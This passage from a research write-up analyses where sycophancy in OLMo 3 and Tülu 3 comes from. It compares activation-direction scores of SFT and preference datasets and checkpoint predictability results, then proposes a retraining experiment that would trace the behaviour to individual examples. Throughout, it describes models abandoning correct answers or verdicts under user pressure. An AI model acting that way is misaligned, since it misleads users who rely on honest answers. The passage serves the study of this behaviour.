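Even if all 60,000 removed pairs came from the delta-learning half, that half would still have 65,000 pairs, enough to produce most of the effect. Another of their tests gives better evidence that the signal is spread across many pairs. They ranked pairs by how much a system prompt telling the model to yield to pressure raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. With the standard OLMo settings, training on the top 25,000 pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs.

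### Why mathematics data ranked highest

Yang and colleagues approached the data differently and scored it against a direction in each model's activations. They took 450 opinion questions, each with an answer $c_i^+$ that agrees with the user and an answer $c_i^-$ that disagrees, and computed

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\big[a(p_i,c_i^+)-a(p_i,c_i^-)\big], \qquad s(x)=\big(\bar a(x)-\mu\big)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

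Here $a(p_i,c)$ is the activation at the answer letter after prompt $p_i$, $\bar a(x)$ is the average activation over a training response, and $\mu$ is the average over the sampled training data. A positive score means a response lies further in the sycophantic direction than average.

SFT and preference data had similar average scores, at 0.052 and 0.066 respectively in OLMo 3 and 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu 3. But the OLMo 3 Instruct model was trained on 17 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each of the three models came from SFT. Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT probably exposes models to more sycophancy.

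That comparison of volume treats each SFT example and each preference pair as equally influential. For DPO, the gap between a pair's two responses matters more than their average score. Chosen responses scored slightly higher than rejected ones in all three models, so the preference data also favored the direction.

OLMo 3's top four datasets were Tülu 3's grade-school math problems about invented people, a set of Python tasks, OpenMathInstruct 2, and FLAN (a collection of older language tasks). Tülu 3's top three were also mathematics and code. A typical high-scoring response begins by saying that the problem requires calculating Mr. Johnson's costs at a swimming pool, which isn't flattery in the ordinary sense.

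Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples often mention named people and use positive words. Alternatively, the direction may partly represent accepting whatever the prompt states, as a worked solution accepts the facts of a problem. When Yang and colleagues added the direction strongly to a model's activations, the model tended to answer "Agree" even when matching the user's view required "Disagree". Neither explanation easily fits CoCoNot, which ranked fourth for Tülu 3 although it teaches models to decline requests and correct false premises. FLAN's score may partly reflect its one- or two-word answers, since this kind of averaging can give such short answers extreme values.

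The paper describes these scores as suggestive, not causal. It doesn't test the effect of removing any of the datasets and retraining, and the direction is also uncertain in some cases. Adding it to OLMo 3 at the layer used for scoring raised judged sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.4, though subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 11 points. For Tülu 3, dataset rankings based on the base model and the final model had a correlation of just 0.18.

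Yang and colleagues' scores along a sycophancy direction were almost the same for the delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs, at 0.069 and 0.061. But in Blank and colleagues' retraining, the delta-learning pairs made OLMo 3 give in nearly twice as often as the GPT-judged pairs did. This may be because the direction came from questions about opinions, while the retraining tested factual answers. Still, a dataset's score along one sycophancy direction evidently can't predict every kind of sycophancy.

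### The same average, different prompts

Huang and Cai measured sycophancy in 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines, using 240 short moral accounts. They inserted a verdict into the conversation that the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable, then measured how much more likely the model was to abandon it after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, this difference grew from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mixture. Post-training then lowered it in the Instruct model and raised it in the Think model, by about 0.15 or less. The mid-training jump appears when the conversation uses plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. With the official chat template, the early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension check.

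Their other coefficients for each stage don't measure an amount of sycophancy. They show how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which prompts make the final model give in. Huang and Cai first predict the final model's response to pressure on each prompt from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. Then they add that checkpoint's own responses to pressure and calculate

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with the pressure responses}}{\text{squared error without them}}$$

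on prompts held out from fitting. A value of 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure don't improve the prediction, and 1 means that they make it perfect.

| Final model | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These values don't measure how much of the Instruct model's sycophancy each stage caused, so the increase from 0.53 to 0.92 doesn't mean that DPO caused 39% of it. The DPO checkpoint also has less training left, so it should resemble the final model more closely.

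The average effect of pressure can therefore stay the same while its effect on individual prompts changes. For example, pressure might raise a model's chance of giving in by 0.8 on two of four prompts and have no effect on the other two. After more training, it could have that effect only on the other two, and the average increase would still be 0.4.

Huang and Cai found that two assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B differed greatly in how much a user's opinion swayed them. For an account of someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, a user's opposing opinion raised the probability of abandoning the planted verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant. Researchers tracing a model's sycophancy therefore need prompts on which that model gives in, since prompts chosen with a related model may miss the behavior.

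### An experiment that could trace sycophancy to examples

No published study appears to have used gradients to trace sycophancy in OLMo or Tülu to individual examples and then checked the result by retraining. The filtering test in *Concept Influence* comes closest, but half of the examples in its datasets were harmful, which made the task much easier than finding the source of a behavior in Dolci.

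OLMo 3 7B Instruct is a good model for a full test because DPO changed its behavior so much. Its SFT run starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the experiment would cover the Instruct examples and treat anything learned from the Think data as given.

**Query set and measure.** Researchers could take 500 factual questions that the SFT and DPO checkpoints both answer correctly, plant the correct answer, and continue each conversation with either a bare objection or a neutral remark. Let $p_i(u)$ be the probability of the correct option after message $u$, as a share of the probability given to all the options. A suitable measure is

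$$\phi = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\left[\log\frac{p_i(\text{neutral})}{1-p_i(\text{neutral})}-\log\frac{p_i(\text{objection})}{1-p_i(\text{objection})}\right].$$

If the correct option has a probability of 0.98 after the neutral remark and 0.80 after the objection, that question contributes 2.5. Subtracting one term from the other removes changes that any follow-up message would cause. The final evaluation should use new questions, differently worded objections and sampled replies. It should also include planted wrong answers, because a model that never changes its answer would score well on the main test. Opinion agreement and emotional validation need separate query sets, since they developed at different stages.

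A single backward replay of training, starting from the averaged query gradient, could score the DPO preference pairs and then the SFT examples. It would need to use OLMo 3's length-normalized loss and account for the DPO reference model. Replays this long may be inaccurate, so researchers should first check the predictions on random subsets. For comparison, they should also rank the same data with EK-FAC, LESS, an activation probe and a language-model judge.

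The removals need to be much larger than 60,000 pairs. Removing 25, 50, 75 and 90% of the preference data would show how much can be removed before the effect disappears. An addition test may be more revealing, because DPO on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs barely changed the model. If DPO on the 10,000 highest-ranked pairs raised its sycophancy rate to 25%, the ranking would have found unusually influential examples. For SFT, removing 1, 5, 10 and 25% of the data would test for causes concentrated in a few examples and causes spread across many. Each retrained model should then go through DPO again.

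The random baseline selections should match the ranked ones in number, source and response length. For preference pairs, the same models should also have written the responses. Otherwise, a ranking could beat the baseline just by choosing delta-learning pairs, whose effect researchers already know. All compared runs should have the same number of training steps.

**Seeds and compute.** Researchers could separate the effects of the two stages by combining three versions of the SFT data (complete, top-ranked examples removed, random examples removed) with the same three versions of the preference data. With five seeds, the nine combinations need 15 SFT runs and 45 DPO runs. If rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the difference between two combinations would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, small compared with the 19 points that DPO added. At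 about 120 GPU-hours per SFT run and 80 to 300 per DPO run, the main comparison would take roughly 5,400 to 15,300 GPU-hours, at most 7% of the compute used to pretrain OLMo 3 7B.
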